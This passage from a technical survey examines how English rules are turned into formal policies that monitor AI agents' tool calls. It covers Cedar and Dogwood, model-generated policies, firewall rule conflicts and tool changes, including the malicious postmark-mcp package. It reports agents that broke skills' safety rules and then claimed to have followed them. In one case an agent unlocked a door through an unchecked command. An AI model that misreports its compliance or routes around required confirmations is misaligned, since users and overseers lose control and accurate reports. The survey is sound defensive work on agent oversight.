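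Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to wider coverage. The 0% applies only to the 23 hand-coded rules, so runs could still violate the other 65, and the generated policy would catch some of those violations. But the generated policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs, and a policy that forbade all writing would have blocked all 86.

How often each rule fired suggests that the generated policy came close to such a ban. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require confirmation before a write. They are effectively one check because both read the same flag, `pending_write_confirmed`, which becomes true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed in their latest message. A run in which the user gives one instruction and sends no further messages can't pass this check. The six sets contain 358 runs that attempted a write, so 416 firings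 are enough for every such run to have had at least one.

These blocks may be correct, because the written policy does require confirmation. But the test replays recordings, as in Shavit's test, so the agent can't react to a refusal. A live agent might ask the user to confirm, get a yes and finish the task. Or the flag might not register the yes, for example because the confirmation arrives as a tool's result instead of a message. The replay can't show which would happen.

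The last column shows that the policy does more than stop writes. Mondl and colleagues state that it can't block a run with no write attempt, yet by their own figures it blocked 82 of 214 such runs with the guardrails in place. The most likely causes are a rule that forbids any call after a tool error, which fired 346 times, and a rule that forbids fetching more than 50 records at once, which fired 139 times. The written policy requires only that agents retrieve what they need, and Mondl and colleagues chose the number 50 themselves. The error rule could also leave a live agent stuck, because it forbids every call until one succeeds, unless other software resets the error flag.

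The case for wider coverage has other weaknesses. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 rules their policy covers. Their appendix gives a source for each of its 39 forbid rules. Nineteen cite 17 numbered provisions of the written policy. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 from the code of Hong and colleagues' server to make the comparison fairer, and these account for a third of all firings. One of them, which fired 280 times, blocks any order for a test or referral whose priority isn't "stat" (urgent). It conflicts with a rule from the written policy that forbids marking an order urgent unless the user asked for that.

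The generated policy also misses violations that the earlier work found. Of the 300 ordinary runs with general web requests, 117 violated the 23 rules, but the generated policy blocked only 91, so it let at least 26 violating runs through. Its only allow rule permits every action, which reverses default deny. Most of the forbid rules list the tools they cover by name, so they wouldn't apply to a new tool for deleting records.

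Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the policy, so the block rates can't show whether the policy blocks only the actions it should. They do report from field testing that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch the protection off.

### How much depends on the wording

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 recreate 47 policies for AWS accounts from a software engineer's descriptions. When the descriptions were loose, most of the recreated policies allowed some requests that the originals refused and refused some that the originals allowed. GPT-4 did much better when the engineer used a fixed format such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`. Newer models also do better with precise descriptions than with loose ones.

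Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, removed the human description altogether. They used 580 policies, made by altering 41 that people had posted on AWS forums, and sent each one on a round trip:

1. A model reads policy P and explains it in English, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild it.
2. The same model, in a fresh session, writes a policy P′ from the explanation alone.
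3. A solver checks whether P and P′ allow exactly the same requests.

The best model without a reasoning mode recreated 45.8% of the policies exactly. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Grok 3 did best at 93.7%. The others scored above 86%, except for a version of Claude that scored 36%. That version's explanations of the original and recreated policies still closely resembled each other, so comparing explanations is a poor way to detect that policies differ.

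The 93.7% is probably close to an upper limit for ordinary translation, because the model that wrote the explanation was working from the finished policy, which a compliance officer writing a rulebook doesn't have. The same experiment gave the models 20 sample requests per policy, half allowed, and asked for a decision on each. The best model got only 67.9% right, where guessing would get 50%. Deciding a request requires working out how the rules combine, while recreating a policy can come close to copying its structure.

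Vatsa and colleagues describe a dilemma they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". If the owner can specify the policy completely in formal terms, a conventional program can compile it without a language model. If the owner can only describe it in English, there is nothing exact to check the model's output against. The dilemma is real but slightly overstated, since an owner who can't specify the whole policy may still be able to state some things it must allow and some it must never allow.

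### Training a model on checked policies

RAISE uses partial checks of this kind to train models. Each of its main 5,800 scenarios has a written requirement, a Cedar schema and a set of checks, and a generated policy counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Each check has a reference policy R and a limited set of requests D. In the notation for permit sets, there are three types:

- Ceiling: A(P) ∩ D ⊆ A(R). Within D, the policy allows nothing that R doesn't.
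- Floor: A(R) ∩ D ⊆ A(P). Within D, the policy allows everything that R does.
- Liveness: A(P) ∩ A(R) ∩ D ≠ ∅. The policy allows at least one request that R allows, so the work remains possible.

A policy fails a ceiling check when it permits too much and a floor check when it restricts too much. The liveness check catches policies that pass every ceiling check by refusing everything.

Zhou and colleagues first trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 4,386 correct policies, then used reinforcement learning on 1,039 other scenarios. The model writes eight policies for each scenario and gets a reward for each correct one. When all eight fail, as happened with about a third of scenarios, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. RAISE then selects up to four of the checks that failed most often and has the model write new policies. For each new policy, the model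 gets a hint about one check and usually a request that an earlier policy decided wrongly. The training update treats the successful policies as answers to the original prompt, so the model doesn't need hints later.

| Model | Valid policies | Correct policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, detailed prompt | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on correct policies | 99.2% | 42.9% |
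| Qwen3.5-9B, full RAISE training | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, full RAISE training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

The two large models passed about 70% of the individual checks, so most of their policies were partly right. They also had only one attempt, with a short prompt and no feedback. The trained models had learned from scenarios in the same 44 domains as the test, and Zhou and colleagues had produced both with the same software. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may partly have learned how that software interprets ambiguous requirements. More than half of its policies were still wrong.

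Two further results show how much the interpretation matters. After the first stage of training, Zhou and colleagues gave the smaller model a description of each check it had failed, and its success rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. Telling it only that it had failed added two points. They also tested this model on the rules of one invented organisation, where it got 7.8% right. Adding the list of checks to its prompt raised this to 58.2%. After training on 1,024 examples from the same organisation, it got 94.9% right without the list. An organisation with a stable set of tools and a thousand checked examples could therefore expect good translations, but few have that many examples.

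### Four recurring errors

One error is a missing condition. In an example from RAISE, a company restricts its finance managers to paying approved invoices during business hours, but waives the need for approval when they are on the corporate network. An obvious translation gives this exception a rule of its own (both rules would also check that the person is a finance manager):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
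when { context.isBusinessHours && resource.invoice.status == "approved" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.onCorporateNetwork };
```

The second rule lacks the limit on hours, so a manager at the office can issue payments at midnight. The correct policy has a single rule with this condition:

`context.isBusinessHours && (resource.invoice.status == "approved" || context.onCorporateNetwork)`

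The two versions differ only for requests from the corporate network outside business hours, so no test during business hours would reveal the mistake. The original English is also less clear than the checks allow for. It puts both limits in one sentence that ends with the exception, so a reader could take the exception to lift both limits, which would make the first version correct.

Models also invent attributes. A model might write a rule that requires `context.input.vendor_verified`, although the payment tool takes only a recipient and an amount. Cedar's validator catches this reliably if the schema is accurate. With a plain prompt, fewer than 0.3% of the untrained Qwen models' policies were valid, and most of the rest failed to parse or didn't match the schema. Repairing an invalid policy is risky because the easiest way for a model to satisfy the validator is to delete the condition.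 If the condition was in an allow rule, the repaired policy is valid but allows more than the rule did with the condition.

A schema can be too coarse to express a rule precisely. Nearly half of Mondl and colleagues' forbid rules receive all of a tool's arguments as one long string, which they can only search for patterns. An early version of the limit on the number of records listed forbidden values one by one and missed 75, 1,000 and 10,000. Once the schema declared the argument as a number, the rule became `context.input._count > 50`. Another rule should check that a new record belongs to the patient the agent has been discussing, but it can only check that the string mentions some patient, so a separate rule relies on outside code to compare the two patients.

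Finally, some rules depend on earlier actions, which Cedar does not track. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same request the same answer whatever happened before it, and that auditing and automated reasoning both rely on this. For example, if a bank forbids transferring more than $50,000 in 12 hours, a translator limited to Cedar might write `amount <= 50000`. This policy passes validation but lets an agent make ten transfers of $49,000 within that period.

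Mondl and colleagues handle history with ordinary code that reads the conversation and sets flags, such as one for confirmed writes. The flag for urgent orders depends on a list of words that includes "rush", "hurry" and "asap". Cedar then applies the rule exactly, but its validator and solver can't detect a bad word list.

### Policy generation in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a tool that translates English rules into policies as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a model drafts the policies in Cedar and validates them against the tools' schema. Automated reasoning then looks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This can catch a rule that allows everything or nothing, but without a formal version of the intended set I, it can't detect that a limit of $5,000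 should have been $500. The drafts are suggestions, which the service deletes after seven days unless the customer turns them into policies, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*. Before enforcing a policy, the customer can run it in a mode that only logs its decisions.

AgentCore also supports Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts all existing Cedar policies and adds conditions about earlier calls in the same session. In Dogwood, a payment rule for the accounts assistant could be:

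```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 15m Action::"lookup_vendor"::response{
        output.account: context.input.recipient
    }
};
```

The assistant can pay an account only if a vendor lookup returned that account in the last 15 minutes.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service translates a whole document. The service splits compound sentences into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. It translates the rest, then runs the compiler and returns any errors to the model, which has a limited number of attempts to fix them. Setting rules aside before translation matters because a model might otherwise turn a rule that Dogwood can't express into a valid policy that enforces something else. AWS's examples of such rules include a ban on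 wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar, and a daily limit across several sessions, because each policy has access to only one session.

In the worked examples, the translator has to decide much that the document leaves open. One rule caps the total "transferred" in 12 hours at $50,000, and the translation counts every attempt, including refused ones. AWS considers this the safer reading, but if an agent attempts a $60,000 transfer and the monitor refuses it, the customer can't transfer even $10 for the next 12 hours. Another rule limits refunds to $2,500, which becomes `context.input.amount <= 2500`. If the tool counts in cents, the real limit is $25, and the mistake can't be seen from a schema that declares the amount only as a whole number.

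The refund rule has a subtler weakness. The document allows refunds "only" in business hours and only up to that limit, and the translation is a permit rule with both conditions. A call needs only one matching permit, so the limits hold only while no other permit covers refunds. If someone later adds a rule permitting supervisors to issue refunds, supervisors can refund any amount outside business hours, much like the finance managers in RAISE's example. A rule forbidding refunds that break either condition would have kept the limits in place. AWS tells customers to compare each policy with the sentence it came from, because validation doesn't confirm that the two mean the same thing. That comparison wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the weakness depends on the other rules.

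### Instructions for a judge instead of code

Some rules concern the meaning of text, so they can't be enforced by comparing fields. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, leave such rules in English and have a language model apply them. Their system reads an application's design documents, extracts the security rules, and sorts them by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. It then converts the rules and some examples into instructions for two judges, one that checks the application's inputs and one that checks its outputs. Security engineers review the instructions before use.

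The extraction missed many rules. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified in documents for a human-resources application, and 19.4% of those in documents for a security operations centre. In both cases, it failed to identify and correctly label any rule about inputs to refuse. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably find more. But a missing rule is hard to notice in any translated policy, because a reviewer who sees only the output has nothing to compare it with.

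With GPT-4o as the judge, 68% to 73% of decisions were correct on 100 test inputs and 100 test outputs for each application. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this a useful first line of defence that blocks most bad inputs. Accuracy alone doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't distinguish bad inputs that the judge let through from good ones that it blocked.

A language model judge also lacks the main advantages of a language like Cedar. It may allow a call once and deny the same call later, and an attacker can address it directly in the text it reads. Its instructions don't define exactly which calls are permitted, so a solver can't compare two versions of them.

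As a compromise, Dogwood lets a fixed rule call a content detector on a single argument. In AWS's example, the monitor blocks a dispute from being filed if a detector gives a confidence of at least 0.2 that the description contains a US Social Security number. The detector can still be wrong, but the rule uses it only to check one field for one kind of content, and the other rules apply regardless of the result.

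## How do rules hide or contradict one another?

Rules usually hide or contradict one another because the same call matches several of them, and the monitor can follow only one. Network engineers have studied this problem in firewalls for decades, and a program can check several hundred firewall rules for it in seconds. The same methods work on agent policies if the rules' conditions are precise enough for a program to compare. But they can't determine which of two conflicting rules the owner meant, and they miss contradictions between rules that never match the same call.

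### How a firewall reads its rules

A firewall decides which packets, the small units in which computers send data, may pass between two networks. Each rule has an action, accept or deny, and describes the packets it matches, usually by protocol, source and destination address, and port (a number that identifies a service, such as 25 for email). The firewall checks each packet against the rules in order and applies the action of the first rule that matches. If none match, it applies a default action, which on Cisco's PIX firewalls is to deny. *FIREMAN*, a 2006 paper by Yuan, Mai and colleagues on a tool for checking firewalls, compares this to a chain of if and else-if statements in a program.

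Under first match, an early rule can easily disable a later one. Yuan and colleagues give an example with two rules:

1. Accept all TCP traffic from the local network.
2. Deny TCP traffic from one part of that network to port 3127.

The MyDoom worm opened a back door on port 3127, so the second rule makes sense. But it never takes effect, because the first rule already accepts every packet that the second would deny.

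### Four relations between rules

Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, classified such faults, which they call anomalies. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, define them as relations between the sets of packets that two rules match. Write M(r) for the set that rule r matches, and let rule i come before rule j:

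| Anomaly | Matched sets | Actions | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadowing | M(i) contains all of M(j) | Different | Rule j never takes effect |
| Generalisation | M(j) contains all of M(i) and more | Different | Rule i is an exception to rule j |
| Correlation | The sets overlap, but neither contains the other | Different | The order decides what happens to packets in the overlap |
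| Redundancy | One set contains the other | Same | Removing one of the rules changes nothing |

A narrower rule that comes before a broader one with the same action is redundant only if no rule between them takes a different action on any packet the narrower rule matches.

Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors, but generalisation and correlation only as warnings, since administrators often put a narrow exception before a broad rule on purpose.

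### A rule that only several others can hide

Suppose an office has 256 computers, numbered 0 to 255, and its firewall denies outgoing traffic by default. The rules are:

1. Deny email from computers 0–127.
2. Deny email from computers 128–255.
3. Accept email from all computers.
4. Accept every service from computers 0–63.
5. Accept web traffic from computer 7.

Comparing the rules in pairs reveals several anomalies. Rule 5 is redundant because rule 4 already accepts everything from computer 7 that rule 5 would. Rules 1 and 4 are correlated, since both match email from computers 0–63. Rule 1 comes first, so those computers can't send email, but they could if rule 4 were at the top. Rule 3 is a generalisation of both rule 1 and rule 2, which produces two warnings.

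The pairwise comparison misses the most serious fault, which is that rule 3 never takes effect. Rule 1 alone would leave it half the computers, and so would rule 2 alone, but together they deny everything that rule 3 would accept:

M(3) = M(1) ∪ M(2)

Whoever wrote rule 3 probably believes that the office can send email, when in fact no computer can.

FIREMAN finds this fault because it compares each rule with the combined effect of all the earlier ones. It goes through the list once and keeps track of A, the packets accepted so far, and D, the packets denied so far. An accept rule has no effect if A and D together already contain everything it matches. If all of those packets are in D, the rule is shadowed, and if none are, it is redundant. For the office, the steps are:

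| Rule | Packets it matches that no earlier rule has decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Email from 0–127 | No anomaly |
| 2 | Email from 128–255 | No anomaly |
| 3 | None; all are in D | Shadowed |
| 4 | Everything except email from 0–63 | Warning |
| 5 | None; all are in A | Redundant |

FIREMAN stores each set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a compact structure for logical formulas, instead of listing the packets individually. This lets it check 800 rules in under three seconds. Checking the same rules in pairs would take about 320,000 comparisons.

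Yuan and colleagues prove that FIREMAN finds every misconfiguration of the types they define and reports no false ones. The proof doesn't establish whether the rules match what the administrator wanted, a difference they describe as an "intention gap". On three organisations' firewalls, with 379 rules in total, FIREMAN found no shadowed rules and reported 16 conflicts, all of them warnings about a single list. That list accepted diagnostic messages to four particular machines and then blocked some types of message to their neighbours. Yuan and colleagues think the list was probably correct, so all 16 warnings may have been about rules the administrator intended.

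FIREMAN also checked the rules against a list of traffic that firewalls should generally block, and found eight violations. In one case, an administrator had written a comment about blocking all unroutable addresses, but the rules let some through. Comparing the rules with one another mostly revealed untidiness, and FIREMAN found the security problems only by comparing the rules with something outside the policy.

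### How bad real firewall rules are

Two studies by Avishai Wool provide the best-known figures on firewall mistakes.

| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule sets | 37, all from Check Point firewalls | 84, of which 54 were from Check Point and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Types of error counted | 12 | 36 |

In the first study, *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool found at least one error in every rule set, and all but one had more than one. Nine of the 12 types of error occurred in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let any service in from outside, which Wool calls a gross mistake.

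The second study's results were little better. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) reports that over 60% of firewalls had a rule that let some source use any service at any destination. About 42% accepted Windows file-sharing traffic from outside, which several worms had used to spread. Firewalls running newer software versions didn't have significantly fewer configuration errors.

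Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. In the second, the number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(C) − 10, where C is a measure of complexity. For a Check Point firewall, C is the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of named groups of addresses. The formula gives 14 of the 36 types of error when C is 1,000 and 22 when it is 10,000. Wool concludes that small rule sets are safer, which is probably right. But part of the correlation arises because Wool counts each type of error once, however many rules cause it, and a longer list has more chances to contain each type.

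The samples came from organisations that had paid for an audit or for analysis software, so they weren't random. Organisations with messy firewalls may have been more likely to take part. Wool also co-founded the company that sells the analysis software.

Wool also counted breaches of accepted practice instead of anomalies, so neither study measures how often rules hide one another. Most of the errors are accept rules that are too broad, and a rule set could contain nearly all of them without any two of its rules conflicting.

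### Building rules that can't conflict

Another approach is to generate the ordered rules instead of writing them by hand. With Firmato, a toolkit that Bartal, Mayer, Nissim and Wool presented in 1999, the administrator uses a high-level language to describe the network and the services each role may use, and a compiler writes the firewall's rules. Al-Shaer and colleagues accept that such languages might avoid anomalies, but object that rewriting an existing policy takes far more effort than analysing its existing rules.

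Mohamed Gouda and Alex Liu developed a more general method, structured firewall design, which Liu's dissertation, *A theory for the design and analysis of firewalls*, includes. The administrator draws a decision diagram, which tests one property of a packet at a time. The branches at each test must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible value. For the office, a diagram could be:

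```
email:          from 0–127    -> deny
                from 128–255  -> deny
other services: from 0–63     -> accept
                from 64–255   -> deny
```

Rule 3 can't be added to this diagram as a separate rule. An administrator who wants the office to send email has to change a "deny" under email to "accept", and so has to resolve the contradiction before the firewall runs. A program then converts the diagram into a short list of rules for an ordinary firewall. Those rules may still overlap, but the program orders them so that the firewall applies the decisions shown in the diagram.

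The method guarantees exactly one decision for every packet, but the decision can be wrong. For example, a diagram that accepts every packet satisfies both conditions but protects nothing. Liu's dissertation proposes a separate method, diverse design, that can catch some wrong decisions. Several teams design the same firewall independently, and a program finds the packets on which their versions disagree. This comparison can't reveal a mistake if all the teams misunderstand a requirement in the same way.

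### The same faults in an agent's policy

Cedar and several of the agent policy languages use deny-overrides instead of first match, so reordering the rules changes nothing. An allow rule can never disable a forbid rule, which prevents the fault in the MyDoom example. But a broad forbid rule can still disable a narrower allow rule. Suppose the owner of the accounts assistant wants it to correct suppliers' phone numbers but change nothing else in their records:

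1. Forbid `update_vendor`.
2. Allow `update_vendor` if the field is `phone`.

Moving rule 2 to the top would fix this in a firewall, but under deny-overrides the policy blocks every update in either order. The owner has to put the exception inside the forbid rule, which becomes "forbid `update_vendor` unless the field is `phone`", and leave the allow rule as it is. A translator that turns each English sentence into its own rule could easily produce the faulty pair, because people often write a ban in one sentence and its exceptions in the next.

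Two allow rules can also mislead a reader:

1. Allow `send_money` if the amount is at most $5,000.
2. Allow `send_money` if the amount is at most $500 and the supplier is new.

Rule 1 already allows payments of up to $5,000 to anybody, so rule 2 has no effect, although it looks like a $500 limit on payments to new suppliers. Enforcing that limit requires a rule that forbids payments above $500 to new suppliers. AgentGuardian's rule for reading files had the same fault, because it combined two careful alternatives with a third that accepted almost any path.

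In Al-Shaer and Hamed's classification, rule 2 is redundant, which mostly just makes a firewall slightly slower. In an agent's policy, this kind of redundancy can do more harm than shadowing, because it hides excessive permissions instead of causing a refusal that somebody would notice.

Some redundant rules are worth keeping, however. Under default deny, a rule that forbids `delete_file` has no effect if no allow rule covers that tool. It takes effect if somebody later adds a broad allow rule that does, so a program that tidies policies shouldn't remove it automatically.

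Rule order can also matter again when a system combines several policies. Because Progent checks its handwritten rules first, a handwritten allow rule can shadow a generated forbid rule, even though forbid rules override allow rules within each layer.

### Two bans that leave nothing allowed

The medical-records policy that Mondl and colleagues generated contains a contradiction that the four anomalies don't cover. One rule forbids non-urgent orders, and another forbids marking an order urgent unless urgency was requested, so when a doctor asks for a routine blood test, the policy blocks the order either way.

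A pairwise comparison finds no conflict between the two rules, because both forbid and they match different calls. FIREMAN's method wouldn't report the policy's only allow rule as shadowed either, because that rule permits every action and so still affects other calls. If the policy also had a rule allowing orders that the user hadn't called urgent, the two forbid rules would hide it together, much as rules 1 and 2 hide rule 3 in the office firewall. Without such a rule, comparing rules can't reveal the fault. A program can detect it only if somebody specifies that routine orders must be possible and the program checks the policy against that requirement.

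### Conditions that depend on a classifier

Firewall conditions are exact, since a packet either goes to port 25 or doesn't. Some newer systems use conditions such as "the message is about medicine", which a machine-learning model judges by scoring the message. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between such conditions in a language for routing users' questions to different AI models.

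In one example, one rule sends mathematics questions to one model and another sends science questions to a different one. Each rule applies if its score is above 0.5. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, so both rules match. The mathematics rule has higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics model despite the much lower score. This problem isn't visible in the rules themselves, because their lists of subjects have no entry in common.

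How much a program can check in advance depends on how the system computes the scores:

- **Exact conditions.** If each condition is simply true or false, like the presence of a keyword, a solver can find every conflict.
- **Similarity scores.** An embedding model represents each text as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A rule applies if the text's direction is close enough to a reference direction. With a threshold of 0.8, this means within about 37°, so two such rules can overlap if their references are less than about 74° apart. The calculation doesn't show whether any real text falls in the overlap.
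- **Trained classifiers.** Finding conflicts requires knowing what inputs the classifier will receive, which the policy doesn't specify.

For similarity scores, Liu and colleagues propose making the rules compete. Each score s is replaced with

exp(s / 0.1) / (sum of exp(s / 0.1) over all the competing rules)

so that the new scores add up to 1. Scores of 0.52, 0.89 and 0.31 become about 0.02, 0.97 and 0.003, and only the science rule applies. (The paper gives 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, which is a miscalculation.) Liu and colleagues state that with k rules, any threshold above 1/k lets at most one apply. That holds only in the limit, as the constant 0.1 shrinks towards zero. With three rules, new scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 would let two of them pass a threshold of 0.4. A threshold of at least 0.5 does guarantee a single winner.

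Picking a single winner makes sense for routing, where each question needs one model. Liu and colleagues also recommend it for access control, where a system might infer people's roles from their behaviour. Otherwise, someone who works on biostatistics could look like both a researcher and a medical professional, and receive both sets of permissions.

The method could be dangerous for rules that forbid things. An email may contain both medical records and a password, and if separate rules forbid each, both should apply. An attacker could also add text about another subject to lower the score of the rule that would have blocked the message. Deny-overrides avoids this problem because several forbid rules can apply at once, though an inaccurate classifier will then block more legitimate calls.

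Liu and colleagues also suggest adapting Gouda and Liu's decision diagrams, so that a policy must contain a separate branch for questions about both mathematics and science. They haven't built this, and they don't report how often conflicts occur in real use.

### Contradictory safeguards in agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular job. Many skills include safety rules in plain English, such as "always confirm before deleting". In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow these rules when nobody is attacking them.

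The researchers used fuzzing, running software on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. From the 13,433 skills on the OpenClaw marketplace, they selected 402 that state safety rules, handle sensitive resources and can change something. A language model wrote ordinary user requests for each skill, then varied them to bring the agent closer to breaking the skill's rules. The agent carried out each request three times in a sandbox, and a program checked the recorded actions for forbidden sequences, such as a deletion without prior confirmation.

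The agent broke at least one of the skill's own rules in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). Each skill went through up to 50 rounds of testing, so the share of ordinary requests that go wrong is probably much lower.

Li and colleagues identify contradictory rules as one of six recurring causes of violations, but don't report how many violations they account for. One payment skill forbids collecting sensitive personal information, but its sign-up procedure requires a name, an email address and a phone number. An encryption skill forbids temporary files, but the only documented way to use its tool writes the output to a file. In such cases, agents followed whichever rule came first or was closest to the task, then claimed to have followed both.

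If the payment skill's ban were a forbid rule enforced by a reference monitor, the monitor would block every sign-up, and the user would at least find out that something was wrong. With written instructions, the agent completes the sign-up and the user doesn't learn about the contradiction.

Another of Li and colleagues' cases involves two ways to open the same door. A smart-home skill requires confirmation before the agent unlocks anything. Its usual command for controlling devices includes a check, but it also has a general command that can reach the same lock without one. Asked to unlock the front door, the agent used the general command and opened it without confirmation. As tool-call rules, this might look like:

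1. Allow `set_device` if the user has confirmed.
2. Allow `call_service`.

The rules name different tools, so no call matches both, and comparing the calls they permit reveals no conflict. They conflict only because both tools can unlock the door, a fact the policy doesn't record. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar fault in networks with several firewalls, where packets blocked on one route can reach the same computers by another. Their tool, FIREMAN, can find this fault because it has a map of the network. A comparable check for agents would need a list of everything each tool can affect.

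### Asking a model to find conflicts by reading

Language models can check rules written only in English for contradictions, but they can miss even direct ones. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) tested this with 12 rules for writing program code. For each rule, Mitsui wrote another meant to contradict it directly, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 which existing rules the new one conflicted with. Of the 11 pairs that counted, one model found nine and the other found five. With so few pairs, the difference between the models could be chance.

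Both models did worse on a conflict that Mitsui hadn't planned. One rule required functions to preserve the type of number they receive, so a function given 3.5 should return 29.75. Another required functions to reject invalid input, including "type violations". When Mitsui gave the models all 12 rules, both wrote code that treated 3.5 as a type violation and rejected it. Removing the rule about invalid input fixed the problem. Yet when Mitsui asked each model five times whether the rule about number types conflicted with any of the others, neither ever named the rule about invalid input.

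The two rules have little wording in common, and they conflict only if "type violation" covers a decimal number. An agent's policy could have the same problem if one rule bans "suspicious payments" and another allows refunds to new accounts. This one conflict isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured a related skill on a larger scale. Models read 1,000 conversations, each with policies of about 20 rules, and had to identify the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 54.0% right when the rules were independent and 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions to them. The test is strict, since one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong, and newer models may do better. But a model that often misjudges how an exception changes a rule is unlikely to find contradictions reliably.

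In Mitsui's case, running the code on 3.5 exposed the conflict immediately, because Mitsui had recorded the right answer beforehand. An owner could do the same for an agent by keeping a list of calls with known decisions and rechecking them whenever somebody adds a rule. If the list included a refund to a new account, the recheck would show that the rule against suspicious payments now blocked it, even if nobody had noticed a contradiction in the wording.

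## What happens to a policy when the tools change?

When a tool changes, a policy written for the old version can allow too much, block legitimate calls or fail with an error. The result depends on the change and on how the monitor treats arguments it doesn't recognise. Changes that loosen a policy are the hardest to notice because every call that worked before still works. Software can catch most changes to a tool's published definition, but not a change in what the tool does with the same call.

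### Four changes to `send_email`

Suppose an office assistant has the tool `send_email(recipient, subject, body)`, and its owner wants it to write only to colleagues. Either of these policies does the job, with default deny for everything else:

```
Policy A:  allow send_email if recipient ends with "@firm.com"

Policy B:  allow send_email
           forbid send_email unless recipient ends with "@firm.com"
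```

The table shows how policies respond to four changes in the tool. With strict argument checking, the monitor refuses any argument the owner hasn't approved. With schema validation, a program checks the policy against the tool's new definition before enforcing it.

| Change | Default deny only | Adding strict argument checking | Adding schema validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `recipient` becomes `to` | A blocks all email; B allows any recipient | Both block all email | Both fail visibly |
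| New optional `bcc` | Both allow blind copies to anyone | Both refuse blind copies | No difference |
| New tool `send_message` also sends email | Both block the new tool | No difference | No difference |
| Same definition, but the server secretly copies every email | Both allow the leak | No difference | No difference |

After the renaming, the agent reads the new definition and fills in `to`, so neither policy has a `recipient` to test. Cedar skips any rule whose condition causes an error. The user soon notices that policy A has lost its only allow rule, because no email goes out, but nobody notices that policy B has lost its forbid rule. Some monitors ignore a condition on a missing argument, so even policy A allows any recipient, as happened when Sapien's generator misnamed a parameter. Validation catches the error in both policies, but only if someone runs it when the tool changes, not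 just when the policy does.

The `bcc` argument passes validation because every name in the policy still exists. Default deny doesn't stop it either, because an email to Priya with a blind copy to an attacker matches the allow rule. Strict argument checking blocks it, but also blocks legitimate blind copies until the owner extends the policy. The monitor should do this check itself instead of relying on the server. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on MCP and defences against them, includes servers whose published schema differs from what they accept, so a hidden `bcc` might work without appearing in the tool's definition.

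Default deny safely blocks the new tool, but if the provider has also removed `send_email`, the assistant can't send email at all. A policy will allow the new tool if it has a wildcard that matches the tool's name, such as `mail.*`, or if it allows everything it doesn't forbid, like the medical-records policy that Mondl and colleagues generated.

In the worst case, a tool starts secretly sending copies of data to an outsider. This happened in 2025 with `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the service Postmark (npm is the main registry of JavaScript software). Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally, and version 1.0.16 added only one line, which sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious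 MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads, though the number of people affected may be different.

In this attack, the agent makes a call that the policy allows. The permit set A(P) hasn't changed, but the intended set I has shrunk, because the owner wouldn't want that call if they knew its effect.

### Changed defaults

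Versions of a tool can also differ in the default they use when the agent leaves an argument out. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server. If a call to `create_repository` gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A rule that forbids `private: false` allows this call in both versions, so an operator who rolls the server back to 1.3 can expose code without breaking the rule. Calls with `private: true` created a private repository in both versions, so a policy is safer if it requires the agent to state such arguments.

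The default can change while a person is deciding whether to approve the call. Kim and Kang had a model call a test tool without naming a recipient, at a time when the default destination was authorised. They then changed the default while the call waited for permission. All 12 such calls produced the new effect. To prevent this, they tie each call to the release that the model saw when it wrote the call. They also allow at most one successor, which must first pass a check of its effects on that call.

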